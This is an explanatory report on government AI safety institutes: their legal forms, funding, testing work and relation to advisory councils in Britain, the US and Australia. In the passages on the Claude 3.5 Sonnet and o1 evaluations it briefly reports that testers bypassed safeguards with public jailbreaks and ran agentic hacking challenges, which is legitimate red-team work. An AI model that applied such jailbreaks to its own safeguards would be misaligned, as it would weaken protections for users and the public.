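# AI safety institutes as a governance model: mandates, funding, and the choice between flexible and statutory bodies

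## What an AI safety institute is, and the legal forms a government can give it

An AI safety institute is a government-funded technical body that tests advanced AI models, researches their safety and advises the government. Britain set up the first in November 2023. Nine countries and the European Union now belong to an international network of such institutes, or of government offices that do the same work. Most of these bodies were set up by a minister's or president's decision rather than by legislation. Several have changed their names. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by November 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

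The model dates from the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) presented the new body as the successor to a Frontier AI Taskforce launched earlier that year. The American institute followed from a presidential order that same autumn. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, governments issued a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety. Ten members then launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) in San Francisco on 21 November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025, the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced that the group had dropped "safety" from its name and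 become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator.

The network develops shared evaluation methods. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the network's first best-practice guidance, which covers how to choose a benchmark, keep two laboratories' results comparable, and draw out a model's full capabilities. Members have also published separately on harder questions. The Canadian institute, for example, argued that evaluators should disclose their aims and methods but withhold details that would help someone build a weapon or break a model's safeguards.

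### What the institutes do

The British founding paper gave AISI three functions: evaluating advanced models, doing basic safety research, and passing information between companies, governments, researchers and the public. The research covers topics that industry may neglect, including the science of evaluation, since testers can easily underestimate what a model can do. Most later institutes have some version of these three functions.

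The UK government wanted a public body to do the testing because developers tested their own models to no common standard, and nobody outside could verify the results. Some tests also require information that governments keep secret, such as what would help someone make a chemical weapon. The same paper stated that AISI would not act as a regulator, certify any system as safe, or take responsibility for a company's decision to release a model.

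### A pre-deployment evaluation, from agreement to report

A pre-deployment evaluation tests a model's capabilities and safeguards before the public can use it. A well-documented early case is the evaluation of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in October 2024. It followed memoranda of understanding that the US institute signed with Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute sits inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, and NIST announced the memoranda on 29 August 2024 in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Each memorandum set the terms for the institute to receive major new models before and after release.

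Anthropic then gave the American and British institutes access to the model for a limited period. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the two teams ran separate but complementary tests of its abilities in biology, cyber attacks and software development, and of the strength of its safeguards. They asked it questions, gave it tasks to complete with software tools, had scientists watch it work, and tried to trick it into answering harmful requests. They gave Anthropic their findings before the model's release on 22 October and published a report on 19 November.

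The joint report on OpenAI's o1 model by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describes the working procedure more fully. Staff first ran the tests on a small development set of tasks and read the results by hand, looking for faults that had held the model back. They adjusted the prompts and the test environment, ran the full set, returned to the development set to fix the remaining problems, and ran the full set again. The repetition matters because failing a hacking task through a badly formatted command is very little evidence about whether a model can hack. The early version of o1 had trouble of this kind, and the testers had to build workarounds.

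In the American cyber tests, o1 worked as an agent. It received a task and a list of tools and wrote a command, which the testers' software ran in a sealed environment before returning the result. This cycle repeated for up to 100 messages. The main score, Pass@10, was the share of 40 public hacking challenges that the model solved at least once in ten attempts. o1 scored 45%, against 35% for the best comparison model. US AISI and UK AISI measured uncertainty as the standard deviation across tasks divided by √(N−1), where N is the number of tasks. For a score of 45% on 40 tasks, that is about eight percentage points, so o1's ten-point lead is suggestive at best. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency also read the transcripts, help that a private testing firm would struggle to get.

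The models in these reports are long out of date, so the caveats are now more useful than the scores. The two institutes warned against reading the o1 results as a sign that a system was safe or fit for release. Testing time was short, the version tested lacked some of the protections planned for the public one, and the testers spent far less than a human would have cost on the same tasks, so the results may understate what the model could do.

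The Sonnet case also shows that the institutes could test a model but not stop its release. In most cases, the American team got around the model's built-in safeguards using publicly available jailbreaks (prompts designed for that purpose), and the British team reported much the same. Anthropic had these findings and released the model. Earlier research had found similar weaknesses in other systems, so the decision was not unusual for the industry.

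All of this depends on voluntary access, meaning that a developer agrees to let an institute test its models although no law requires it to. Such agreements can produce a good deal of work. NIST announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI* reported that CAISI claimed to have completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of unreleased models.

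A developer can withdraw its agreement, and its own government can press it to do so. In September 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American authorities had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose report Business Standard published as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. About two weeks later the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its position. Reuters relayed that account in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026), and said that Trump's spokespeople and the two companies had not immediately commented.

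### Institutes, advisory bodies and regulators

Two older kinds of public body, advisory bodies and regulators, do related work. An advisory body is a council or committee, mostly of outside experts, that gives a government opinions but has no testing staff or laboratory. A regulator has legal power to require, forbid or punish conduct by companies.

| | AI safety institute | Advisory body | Regulator |
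|---|---|---|---|
| Who staffs it | Engineers, scientists and subject specialists on the public payroll | Mostly outside experts serving part-time, with a small secretariat | Permanent officials, including lawyers, investigators and technical staff |
| What it produces | Test results, research, methods and guidance | Opinions and recommendations | Rules, licences, investigations and penalties |
| What it can compel | Usually nothing | Nothing | Whatever its law allows, such as handing over information, changing a product or paying a fine |
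| Who can close it | Usually the minister or president who set it up | The same, unless a law created it | Usually only the legislature |

The columns describe typical cases, and a government can combine them. In American car safety, for example, which the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) compared with AI, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets the safety standards. In *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, the Brussels think tank CFG found that only one of the AI bodies it examined in 2024, the European Union's AI Office, had regulatory powers. CFG expected the office to have some difficulty winning companies' trust while also enforcing the law against them.

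### Five legal forms, in order of permanence

The least permanent arrangement is a team inside a ministry. AISI, the best-known case, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The minister writes the mandate, meaning both the body's tasks and the document that sets them. AISI's mandate was a command paper, which a minister presents to Parliament without needing a vote. It left the institute free to adjust its activities within a broad mission. The ministry funds the team from its own budget. To close the team, the minister has to make the decision and redeploy some civil servants.

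A unit inside an existing agency has a more durable host. An act of Congress founded NIST in 1901, but no act created its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The agency's head, or the minister above, decides what such a unit does and can change it substantially. CAISI's current mandate still includes voluntary agreements with developers and tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks. It also tells the centre to assess foreign systems and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. The unit's funding depends on how the agency divides its budget, unless the legislature earmarks a sum. An executive order to the agency can end the unit. It is easy to start and easy to fold back into the agency, because the agency already provides the laboratories and employs the staff, and would remain after the unit closed.

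An arm's-length body without a statute is further from the minister, and is often a company or foundation with its own board. Britain's national measurement institute, the National Physical Laboratory, is a government-owned company. The company's articles and an agreement with the sponsoring ministry set out its mandate. The ministry funds the body by grant or contract, and the body may be free to earn other income. The owner can abolish it without a vote in the legislature, either by winding up the company or by ending its funding. This is slower and much more public than disbanding a team, because there are leases, creditors and employment contracts to deal with.

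A legislature creates a statutory body by passing an act that sets out its mandate and functions. Ministers commonly appoint the board, and the money usually still comes through a ministry. Abolishing the body normally takes another act, though the founding act may provide a shorter route. For example, the 2022 act behind the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds speculative science, lets ministers dissolve the agency by regulations, but only after ten years.

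A statutory regulator has the same legal footing and also has powers over companies. The act and the rules made under it set its mandate. Part of its budget may come from fees paid by the firms it oversees, as with Ofcom, the British communications regulator. To abolish it, the legislature has to repeal the act and decide what happens to the duties companies already owe.

The European AI Office is hard to place on this scale because it is part of the European Commission's administration, like a team in a ministry, but enforces a law passed by the EU legislature.

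### How governments commit the money

In Britain the Treasury holds a spending review every few years and agrees spending limits with each department for the period. The review of June 2025 fixed day-to-day budgets up to 2028–29 and capital budgets up to 2029–30. These limits apply to each department as a whole. A review may name a figure for a particular institute, but the department manages the allocation, a later review can change it, and Parliament votes the funds each year. CFG described AISI's funding in 2024 as secured until 2030, but that security rested on a government commitment to maintain the yearly sum. Such a commitment can help a director hire staff, but no court would enforce it.

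An Australian budget shows the cost of each new measure in the coming financial year and in the three years after it, called the forward estimates. A headline figure such as "A$40 million over four years" (an invented example) is the total for all four years. Parliament's annual appropriation acts generally provide only the first year's money for a body of this kind, and the rest is the government's plan. A measure can be ongoing or terminating. Funding for a terminating measure drops to zero after its last year, so the institute has to argue for its existence again in a later budget.

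In the United States, Congress authorises programmes and funds them through separate acts. An authorisation act sets up or continues a programme and may permit spending up to a stated sum. The money comes from an appropriation act, normally for a single fiscal year starting on 1 October. If Congress misses that date, it usually passes a stopgap, which generally holds agencies' funding near the previous year's level and blocks new activities. Congress can appropriate less than it authorised, or nothing, and it can also fund work that no authorisation act mentions. If a bill wrote the American centre into law and authorised a budget for it, another committee would therefore still decide the centre's funding each year.

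### Four meanings of permanence

People who call for a "permanent" institute tend to conflate legal existence, independence from ministers, multi-year funding and compulsory powers. A government can grant any one of these without the others.

Protecting an institute's legal existence gives it only narrow security. A statute stops a minister from abolishing the institute by signature, but does little to stop a minister from leaving the director's post empty. An institute can also last without a statute. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the American institute in January 2025, but the institute continued under NIST.

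Independence depends on other provisions, which settle who appoints and dismisses the head, whether the body needs clearance to publish, and whom its staff report to. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that CAISSI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the administration would soften or suppress findings, while others thought that closeness to the president might bring the centre more prominence and money. The former officials spoke anonymously and the White House did not answer specific questions, so it is uncertain how the arrangement works in practice. The lack of a permanent leader and the halt in publishing are easier to verify, and an act that only established the centre would not have prevented either of them.

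Multi-year funding lets an institute offer researchers longer contracts and reserve computing time in advance. AISI has had such funding as a team within a ministry, while a statutory body that depends on annual appropriations may not know its budget for the next fiscal year.

Compulsory powers are a separate choice, and they vary in strength. A law might require developers only to report incidents, or to hand over models for testing, or to delay a release until the tests are done. The institute does not need to hold the power, since a regulator could order the tests and the institute could run them. Most countries face a further difficulty because the leading developers are American. A British act could require companies that sell in Britain to submit their models to AISI. If such an act had been in force in September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic would have faced a demand from the British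 government and an opposite request from the US government.

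## Advisory councils in Britain and the United States

Britain and the United States both took advice on AI from committees of outside experts before either had an institute to test models. British ministers set up the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) in 2018 and the AI Council in 2019, but neither existed by early 2025. The US Congress created the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC) by law, and it still exists but appears to have held no meeting since January 2025.

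### The UK AI Council

The AI Council advised ministers on AI policy and promoted the technology's adoption. The secretaries of state for business and for digital affairs approved its founding document, a short set of terms of reference that set no budget. Under these terms, members served as volunteers for up to three years at a time and gave about two days a quarter, including a half-day meeting. A few civil servants from the Office for AI, a unit the two departments shared, arranged the meetings and took the minutes.

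The UK government's *AI Council* page lists 19 members, mostly academics and executives from firms including BT and DeepMind. Tabitha Goldstaub, co-founder of the technology events company CogX, chaired the council. On paper, the members had good access to government. Ministers had to attend at least once a year, and departments had to respond to any recommendation by the council's next meeting.

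The AI Council's main product was its *AI Roadmap* of January 2021, which made 16 recommendations on subjects such as research, skills and public trust. The council also urged the government to write a national AI strategy, and the government published one that September. This is the clearest link between the council's advice and a government decision, though the strategy also drew on other work. Allen & Overy's *The UK's National AI Strategy* placed the strategy at the end of a series of official plans on data, digital regulation and innovation.

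In March 2023 the government said it would review the council's role. The council met for the last time on 21 June. According to the AI Council (2023) minutes, an official said the department wanted a "more flexible structure", in which it would consult individual experts as questions came up. Members asked for the new arrangement to provide "critical challenge" and diverse viewpoints.

The new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) followed with a public notice, *AI Council* (2023), on 7 July. It said that members' terms were ending and that a wider group of advisers would complement the department's new Foundation Model Taskforce, which later became AISI. Expiring terms are a weak explanation, since ministers could have appointed new members. They invited the old members to join the wider group, but I doubt much contact followed. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who had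 sat on the council, later told a UK Parliament committee that she had no official role and heard about the government's AI work only through the press.

### The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation

Ministers promised to give the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) a basis in law, but later changed their minds. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) set out its plans in June 2018 in the *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation Consultation*. CDEI would look for gaps in the rules on data and AI, promote good practice and advise the government, but would not regulate. DCMS said it would seek to put CDEI on a statutory footing "as soon as possible", and called this critical to its long-term capacity, independence and authority. Because legislation would take time, CDEI would start work without it.

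The department repeated the commitment that November in its consultation response, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (DCMS, 2018). It now wanted to try out the centre's functions before fixing them in law, as most respondents also preferred. The minister Margot James went further in the Commons, telling MPs that the government fully intended CDEI to be "totally independent" in due course (UK Parliament, *Parliamentary Debate*).

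Until then, CDEI was an advisory committee of DCMS, staffed by civil servants. Roger Taylor chaired the board and had to agree each year's work programme with the secretary of state. The consultation response gave no figure for the budget, though respondents described it as modest. In return for this close control, DCMS offered safeguards, under which the government would respond to substantive recommendations within six months and the secretary of state would lay CDEI's annual report before Parliament.

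Ministers dropped the promised law in stages. Taylor was still pressing for it in February 2020, at an event reported by Policy Connect. That July an MP asked whether an independent, statutory CDEI was still government policy. Ministers replied that they were considering the centre's future functions and would decide its status afterwards (Parallel Parliament, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*, 2020). In September 2021 they announced that CDEI's status as an expert committee was "adequate", that it would not report separately to Parliament, and that its main job would be putting the government's own data and AI policy into practice (UK Parliament, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*, 2021). This change removed much of the case for a statute, since a body that carries out government policy can reasonably work for ministers and does not need the protection from them that a critic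 would.

CDEI's most substantial advice came in two reviews the government commissioned, one on online targeting and the other on bias in algorithmic decisions. In July 2021 the secretary of state, Oliver Dowden, described their results in the UK government's *Letter from Secretary of State to Roger Taylor* (2021). He said the targeting review had significantly informed online safety policy, and listed consultations and a draft bill in areas the review had covered. This does not show that the government adopted particular recommendations. The letter came 17 months after the targeting review, so if it was the formal response, the government missed its own deadline by almost a year.

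CDEI later developed a standard for public bodies to disclose the algorithms they use in decisions about people. An anonymous board member told The Record that central government had not widely adopted it (*British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers*). A former senior official, also anonymous, said CDEI's purpose had become much less clear to the government by the time CDEI was under its fourth prime minister and seventh secretary of state.

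The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's outside advisory board closed on 9 September 2023 without a public announcement. The government again said fixed terms had ended and it would draw on a broader pool of experts. Neil Lawrence, the Cambridge professor who was the board's interim chair, told The Record that nobody had discussed the decision with him beforehand.

DSIT renamed CDEI the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit in February 2024 (DSIT, 2024), and a minister later said that its remit had not changed. The unit had about 33 full-time staff that spring (answer in Parallel Parliament, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit*, 2025). In January 2025 DSIT divided them among the Government Digital Service, a new AI Opportunities Unit and a digital inclusion team. In its farewell post, *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025),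 the unit promised that the Government Digital Service would set up a Responsible AI Advisory Panel. DSIT lasted until 2026, when the government split its responsibilities between two other departments and the Cabinet Office.

### The US National AI Advisory Committee

NAIAC has a statutory basis, which CDEI never got. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021, requires the Commerce Secretary to establish the committee and appoint its members. The U.S. Code section *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee* lists 13 subjects for advice to the president, from competitiveness to legal rights. The committee must report to the president and Congress at least every three years. The act also exempts it from the rule that federal advisory committees lapse after two years unless the government renews them.

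The Commerce Department initially appointed 27 members to the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC) and added four in September 2024. They serve three-year terms and can serve a second, as ExecutiveGov's *Commerce Department Names New National AI Advisory Committee Members* (2024) reported. The act allows outside members travel expenses but provides no salary. Under NAIAC's charter (2024), NIST provides administrative support, and the committee reports to the president and Congress through the Commerce Secretary.

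The committee was productive in its first three years. By its own count (NAIAC, 2024), its first annual report alone contained 14 objectives and 24 actions. It also published recommendations on AI safety, civil rights, scientific research and police use of AI. In December 2023, NAIAC's *Implementation of the NIST AI Safety Institute* (2023) argued that the new American institute needed "hard funding" for full-time researchers and computing. The models it suggested included federally funded research centres, which often have budgets above $100 million.

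It is hard to show that any of this changed policy. The act does not require the president to respond, so there is no official list of accepted and rejected recommendations. On 28 January 2025, eight days after President Trump returned to office, the committee voted for a report with ten priorities for his administration. One purpose was to start a dialogue with the administration's AI leaders, according to Akin's *NIST NAIAC Issues Draft Recommendations on AI Policy Issues* (2025). There is no sign that the committee has met since.

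NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)* page, which the agency updated on 22 July 2026, listed no upcoming meetings and did not name the members, so readers had to email for a list. NIST was still inviting nominations, and had added that members might advise on topics in Trump's AI Action Plan. At least one other NIST committee remained active. NIST (2026) announced a two-day meeting in June of the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, which advises on the agency's own policies and budget.

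The statute probably protected NAIAC from formal closure. NPR's *Trump cuts target federal advisory boards* (2026) reported that the administration had terminated or suspended more than 100 advisory committees. Members of one, on long COVID, learned by email that it had been ended "effective immediately", according to Michigan Public's *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (2026). But the act sets no minimum number of meetings and no deadline for filling seats. NAIAC's second annual report dates from 2024, so its duty to report every three years does not require another until 2027. An administration can therefore leave the committee idle for a long time without clearly breaking the law. Congress may revisit the terms. According to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America’s AI Action Plan* (2026), a House subcommittee held a hearing in January 2026 partly to inform a reauthorisation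 of the act.

### What a council can and cannot do

Advisory councils let a government hear from people it could never hire full-time, and they cost little. The US National Archives put the yearly operating cost of its freedom of information advisory committee at $230,632. An AI council with more staff would cost more, but probably still much less than the £100 million Britain gave the taskforce behind AISI.

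A council can also cover subjects that a testing institute leaves out. CDEI's board worked on data tools already in use, while the taskforce concentrated on advanced models and threats to national security. Expertise in one area does not transfer easily to the other. The law behind NAIAC requires a broad membership, including people from universities, companies, civil rights groups and disability organisations. Publishing a council's advice also lets legislators and journalists compare it with what ministers do.

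None of the three bodies could have run the evaluations that the institutes carried out on o1 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and an AI Council member gave only about eight days a year. Secrecy restricts some advisory groups more than others. Britain's AI Energy Council may discuss only information already cleared for public release, but under the Home Office's *Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies Working Group terms of reference*, that group's members have security clearance and can get a higher level if a topic needs it. Commercial secrets are harder to handle, because the people who know most about AI often work for companies that build it. A DeepMind executive sat on the AI Council, so OpenAI or Anthropic would have had good reason not to show it an unreleased model.

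Councils are also usually slow. The AI Council met quarterly, and The Fulcrum reported that American advisory committees generally have to give at least 15 days' public notice of a meeting. Members can still act quickly between meetings. DSIT credited the AI Council with rapidly gathering intelligence on the needs of AI start-ups early in the pandemic. This helps when ministers want informed opinion, but they may need new test results if a company plans to release a model next week.

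### Keeping a council beside an institute

The usual objection to having both an advisory council and an institute is duplication. Some respondents to the 2018 consultation already thought the field was crowded, when Britain was setting up CDEI, the AI Council and the Office for AI at about the same time. Ministers may also think an institute's scientists give them all the expert advice they need. Australia, for example, cancelled a planned advisory body before it set up its institute.

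An institute's staff are badly placed to criticise the government that employs them, or to campaign for their own budget. NAIAC could do that publicly for the American institute within weeks of its launch. A council can also ask whether an institute is testing for the right things. Lawrence questioned the taskforce's attention to artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system with human-level or greater ability across most tasks, when ministers had practical decisions to make about regulation. He may have been wrong about the priorities, but a government spending £100 million on one view of the risks should want someone to challenge that view.

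The British alternative, a pool of individual experts, gives ministers more flexibility and possibly a wider range of specialists. It also lets officials choose the question and who answers it. A standing council can raise a subject that nobody in government asked about, and its members can object together and have their objection recorded in the minutes.

A council needs few resources to do this, but it needs the right to choose its own topics and publish its advice, and the government must be required to reply. The British bodies had no statutory basis, although the government had deadlines for replying to them. NAIAC is established by law, but that law does not require the president to reply.

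## Australia: from a planned advisory body to an institute and a proposed regulator

Australia cancelled its planned permanent advisory council on AI before appointing any members. In 2026 the government opened a safety institute instead, and that November it announced plans for a regulator that could penalise companies that develop the most advanced models. Labor governed throughout under Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, so these changes in policy did not result from a change of government.

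### A council with a budget and no members

The first body was a temporary AI Expert Group, to which the government appointed 12 specialists in early 2024 after an interim report on safe and responsible AI, according to AAP's *Budget reveals plans to generate AI rules restrictions*. The group advised on "mandatory guardrails", proposed legal duties for AI in high-risk settings. Ed Husic, then the industry minister, wanted a permanent successor that would bring together people from industry, universities and civil society.

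The money for the advisory body came in the budget of 14 May 2024, whose new spending is listed in the Australian Government's *Budget Measures* (2024). The AI package totalled A$39.9 million. iTnews' *Government tables $40m for "safe and responsible" AI* (2024) reported that A$21.6 million of this, over four years, would pay for a reshaped National AI Centre and the advisory body. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Budget 2024-25* gives the same sum but spreads it over five years. The National AI Centre promotes business use of AI, and the department was taking it over from CSIRO, the national science agency. Some later press reports described the advisory body as a A$21.6 million body, but it would have received only part of that money, probably the smaller part.

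The council's failure is unusually well documented because the Senate ordered the government to hand over its papers. Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's news site, used them to report that the department received 275 applications and cut them to 12 nominees. The department spent A$188,337 on advertising, recruitment, background checks and outside advice on the fairness of the process. The waste was embarrassing but small, at less than 1% of the A$21.6 million.

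The shortlist was ready by February 2025, nine months after the budget, when Husic was asking the 12 nominees for the paperwork needed to appoint them. They then heard little for six months, during which Tim Ayres replaced Husic as minister. Press accounts generally say the search took 15 months, but that is the time from the budget to the cancellation.

According to *AI body suddenly scrapped after 15 months spent finding experts*, an ABC News report by Evans (2026), an adviser to Ayres emailed the department on 7 August 2025 to ask when it would tell the candidates about the minister's decision. Officials proposed to write to the 12 nominees and have their contractor notify the other 264 applicants. The minister's office agreed to the letters to the nominees but told officials not to contact the others.

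The public found out in December from the department's written answer to Jane Hume, an opposition senator, which said that appointments "will not proceed". Startup Daily's *Albanese government scraps AI advisory board plan* (2025) reported that officials would rely on existing mechanisms, targeted consultations and the newly announced institute. The Expert Group had already finished its work, and the institute had not yet opened.

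### The government's reasons for flexibility

A spokesperson for the minister told ABC News that a "more dynamic and responsive approach" had superseded the council. The institute would be able to test and monitor AI and advise on gaps in regulation "if and as they emerge", without relying "solely" on outside experts. (Startup Daily's version of the quotation has "responsible" instead of "responsive". The second is more likely to be what the office meant, since ministers had used the same word about the institute in November.)

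Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, gave the fullest argument for the institute when he and Ayres announced it. He said that any rules made that day would be out of date in six or twelve months, while the institute would keep learning, according to the transcript *Doorstop on funding an AI Safety Institute* (Ayres, 2025). In a speech that year, he also rejected making a single agency responsible for AI. Evans reported that the government wanted every existing agency to take responsibility for AI in its own field.

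This is a serious argument against detailed AI legislation but a weak one against an advisory council, which makes no rules and can change its advice whenever it meets. The government's better argument was that it needed its own testing staff. That need justified setting up an institute, but it did not require ministers to cancel the council, especially since the council was cheap and 12 people were already willing to serve on it.

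The internal papers add to the doubt. In August the minister's office prepared lines for officials to use if nominees asked questions. Officials were to cite the "rapidly evolving landscape of AI" and say it was prudent to reconsider how the government obtained expert advice. If pressed about the 15 months, they were to describe a rigorous selection process. The lines that journalists quoted mention economic roundtables and submissions to official inquiries as other sources of advice, but not an institute. Ayres said in November that work on the institute had been under way for a few months, so he may already have had it in mind in August. Or ministers may have dropped the council first and found the replacement later.

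A change of policy on regulation probably mattered more than the pace of technology. The Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, had urged ministers in 2025 to make new AI laws only as a "last resort" and to pause work on the guardrails. It estimated that AI could add A$116 billion to the economy over a decade. The Commission was worried about the cost of regulation, which a council without powers would not have increased. But the department had designed the council to build on the work of the Expert Group, which had dealt mainly with the guardrails. Once ministers lost interest in the guardrails, they had less use for a council that was likely to keep raising them.

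According to Mondaq's *Australia Now Has A National AI Plan. Now What?*, the National AI Plan of 2 December 2025 confirmed that the government had abandoned the mandatory guardrails and would instead update existing laws, issue guidance to businesses and set up the institute. But the plan's safety chapter, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, also committed the government to "update and introduce targeted laws where needed".

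### Objections to dropping the council

Critics objected to the decision for opposite reasons. Alex Hawke, the opposition's industry spokesman, argued in *Labor silences business and panders to unions on AI* (Hawke, 2025) that the government had taken away a forum for business and left companies with no voice in the future of AI. David Pocock, an independent senator, thought ministers were already listening to companies too much. He accused ministers of repeating "industry lines" and urged them to hear more from independent researchers and civil society. The council would have given places to all of these groups, and without it each had to trust ministers to consult the others fairly.

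Toby Walsh, a professor of AI who had sat on the Expert Group, was mainly worried that Australia would act too late. He told ABC radio that the country risked repeating its mistakes with social media, where governments acted after the harm was done. Ayres denied that the government's approach was light-touch, pointing out that existing laws already applied to AI and that regulators enforced them.

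Academics disagreed about how well those laws would work. IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan* quoted Rebecca Johnson, an AI ethicist at the University of Sydney, who compared the plan to regulating drones with road rules. She argued that AI agents carry out tasks as well as producing text, and that laws written for other technologies miss many of the resulting risks. Niloufer Selvadurai of Macquarie Law School welcomed the plan, arguing that AI has so many uses that it makes sense to look for gaps in existing law before writing new laws.

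Selvadurai's approach depends on somebody finding the gaps. The government gave much of that job to the new institute.

### The Australian AI Safety Institute

Ayres and Charlton announced the institute on 25 November 2025, 18 months after Australia promised at the Seoul summit to create one. The summit was in May 2024, the same month as the budget that funded the council. *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* (Ayres and Charlton, 2025) called the institute a "dynamic, fit-for-purpose capability". It would assess new AI systems, share information across government, publish research and advise on where the law needed updating.

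The institute is part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources and has no act of its own. The press generally gave its budget as A$29.9 million. The Australian Government's *Mid-Year Economic and Fiscal Outlook 2025–26* puts it at A$29.8 million over four years, though the yearly figures add up to 29.9 because of rounding:

| Financial year (July to June) | Funding, A$ million |
|---|---|
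| 2025–26 | 3.6 |
| 2026–27 | 10.5 |
| 2027–28 | 7.8 |
| 2028–29 | 8.0 |
| Each year from 2029–30 | 7.9 |

The last row matters most for the institute's security, because it makes the funding ongoing rather than terminating.

A$8 million a year is modest for a body that tests advanced models. Assuming, for illustration, that a specialist costs A$200,000 to A$250,000 a year including overheads, it would employ 32 to 40 people and leave nothing for computing. In Information Age's *Bravo Australia to establish AI Safety Institute*, Alexander Saeri, a researcher at the University of Queensland and MIT, said the institute would need money for computing as well as staff. His Queensland colleague Michael Noetel thought the choice of leader was among the most important decisions, because the institute would have to negotiate with AI companies for access. He wanted somebody with credibility in Silicon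 Valley. *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, an opinion article in Pearls and Irritations, argued for up to A$100 million a year, more than 12 times the ongoing budget.

It is unclear how far the institute has met these conditions. The Australian AI Safety Institute's *About us* page mentions in-house technical specialists but does not say how many staff it has or who leads it. The Parliament of Australia's *Table Request from Canavan to Secretary DISR*, a table in the Senate's budget papers, lists the funding under the department's Technology and Digital Policy division. This suggests the institute began as part of a policy division, with little separation from the officials who advise ministers.

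The institute's stated goals are to analyse and test new models and applications, help regulators respond to harms, and influence how other countries and companies develop and govern AI. It works with CSIRO and the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency. The directorate could help with evaluations that require secret information, much as American security agencies did in the tests of o1. The institute also has memoranda of understanding with leading AI companies, though its web page does not name the companies or describe what access they allow.

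Such a broad mandate is a risk for a small team. In a speech on AI safety, Charlton separated everyday harms, such as unsafe chatbots for children or automated decisions about welfare payments, from the high-impact risks of the most advanced "frontier" models. The institute has to cover both. Saeri had asked for a clear mission statement for this reason, and Noetel had pointed out that other parts of government were already working on current risks. But a broad mandate also makes the institute useful to more agencies, which may protect its budget.

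The institute's early technical work relied heavily on partners. Through the international network, Australia took part in joint tests that compared how countries test models, checked how AI performs in different languages, and examined the risk of agents leaking data, committing fraud or assisting cyber attacks. The institute's page credits this work to Australia and its researchers, so some of it may have come before the institute. Joint exercises let a small institute learn methods it could not develop alone, but they differ from evaluating an unreleased model under a deadline.

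On 25 May 2026 Charlton and Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, signed a memorandum in Canberra. Under it, AISI and the Australian institute share information on the capabilities of frontier models, work together on evaluation methods and exchange research findings, according to the UK Government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. Ayres and Charlton called AISI "world-leading" in *Australia and UK partner to strengthen AI safety and security*. Australia probably has more to gain from the agreement than the UK, since AISI had already been testing models for over two years. The agreement also makes Australia more dependent on AISI's access to those models, and the Trump administration tried to restrict that access four months later.

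### The Office of AI

In July 2026 Prime Minister Albanese took a more direct role, announcing a set of Australian AI Standards with Ayres and Charlton in *AI in Australia's interests*. The standards built on the government's existing expectations for data centres and at first dealt mostly with matters other than frontier safety. The Australian Labor Party's *AI in Australia's interests* (2026) promised faster approvals, simpler checks on energy and water use, and strong protection for artists whose work companies might use to train models.

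To coordinate the design of these standards, the government created an Office of AI in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The change took effect on 15 July, according to White & Case's *Australian AI Update* (2026). Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) noted that the office also brings together AI work from across government. The office does not test models, and the institute stayed in the industry department.

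The office is a sensible fix for Charlton's model. If every agency is responsible for AI in its own field, someone has to notice when two agencies contradict each other or both ignore a problem. The prime minister's department has much more authority over other ministries than a small team in the industry department does.

The following week, several ministers jointly announced safety priorities that included a duty of care for digital services, privacy reform, safety at work, surveillance pricing and the government's own automated decisions. Fraser (2026), in *Australia just outlined more 'AI safety' priorities*, welcomed the renewed energy but questioned whether the plan was coherent. Most of the priorities he listed concerned everyday harms. By then, a frontier model had already caused a different kind of problem on an Australian government website without the government knowing.

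### The Medicare portal incident

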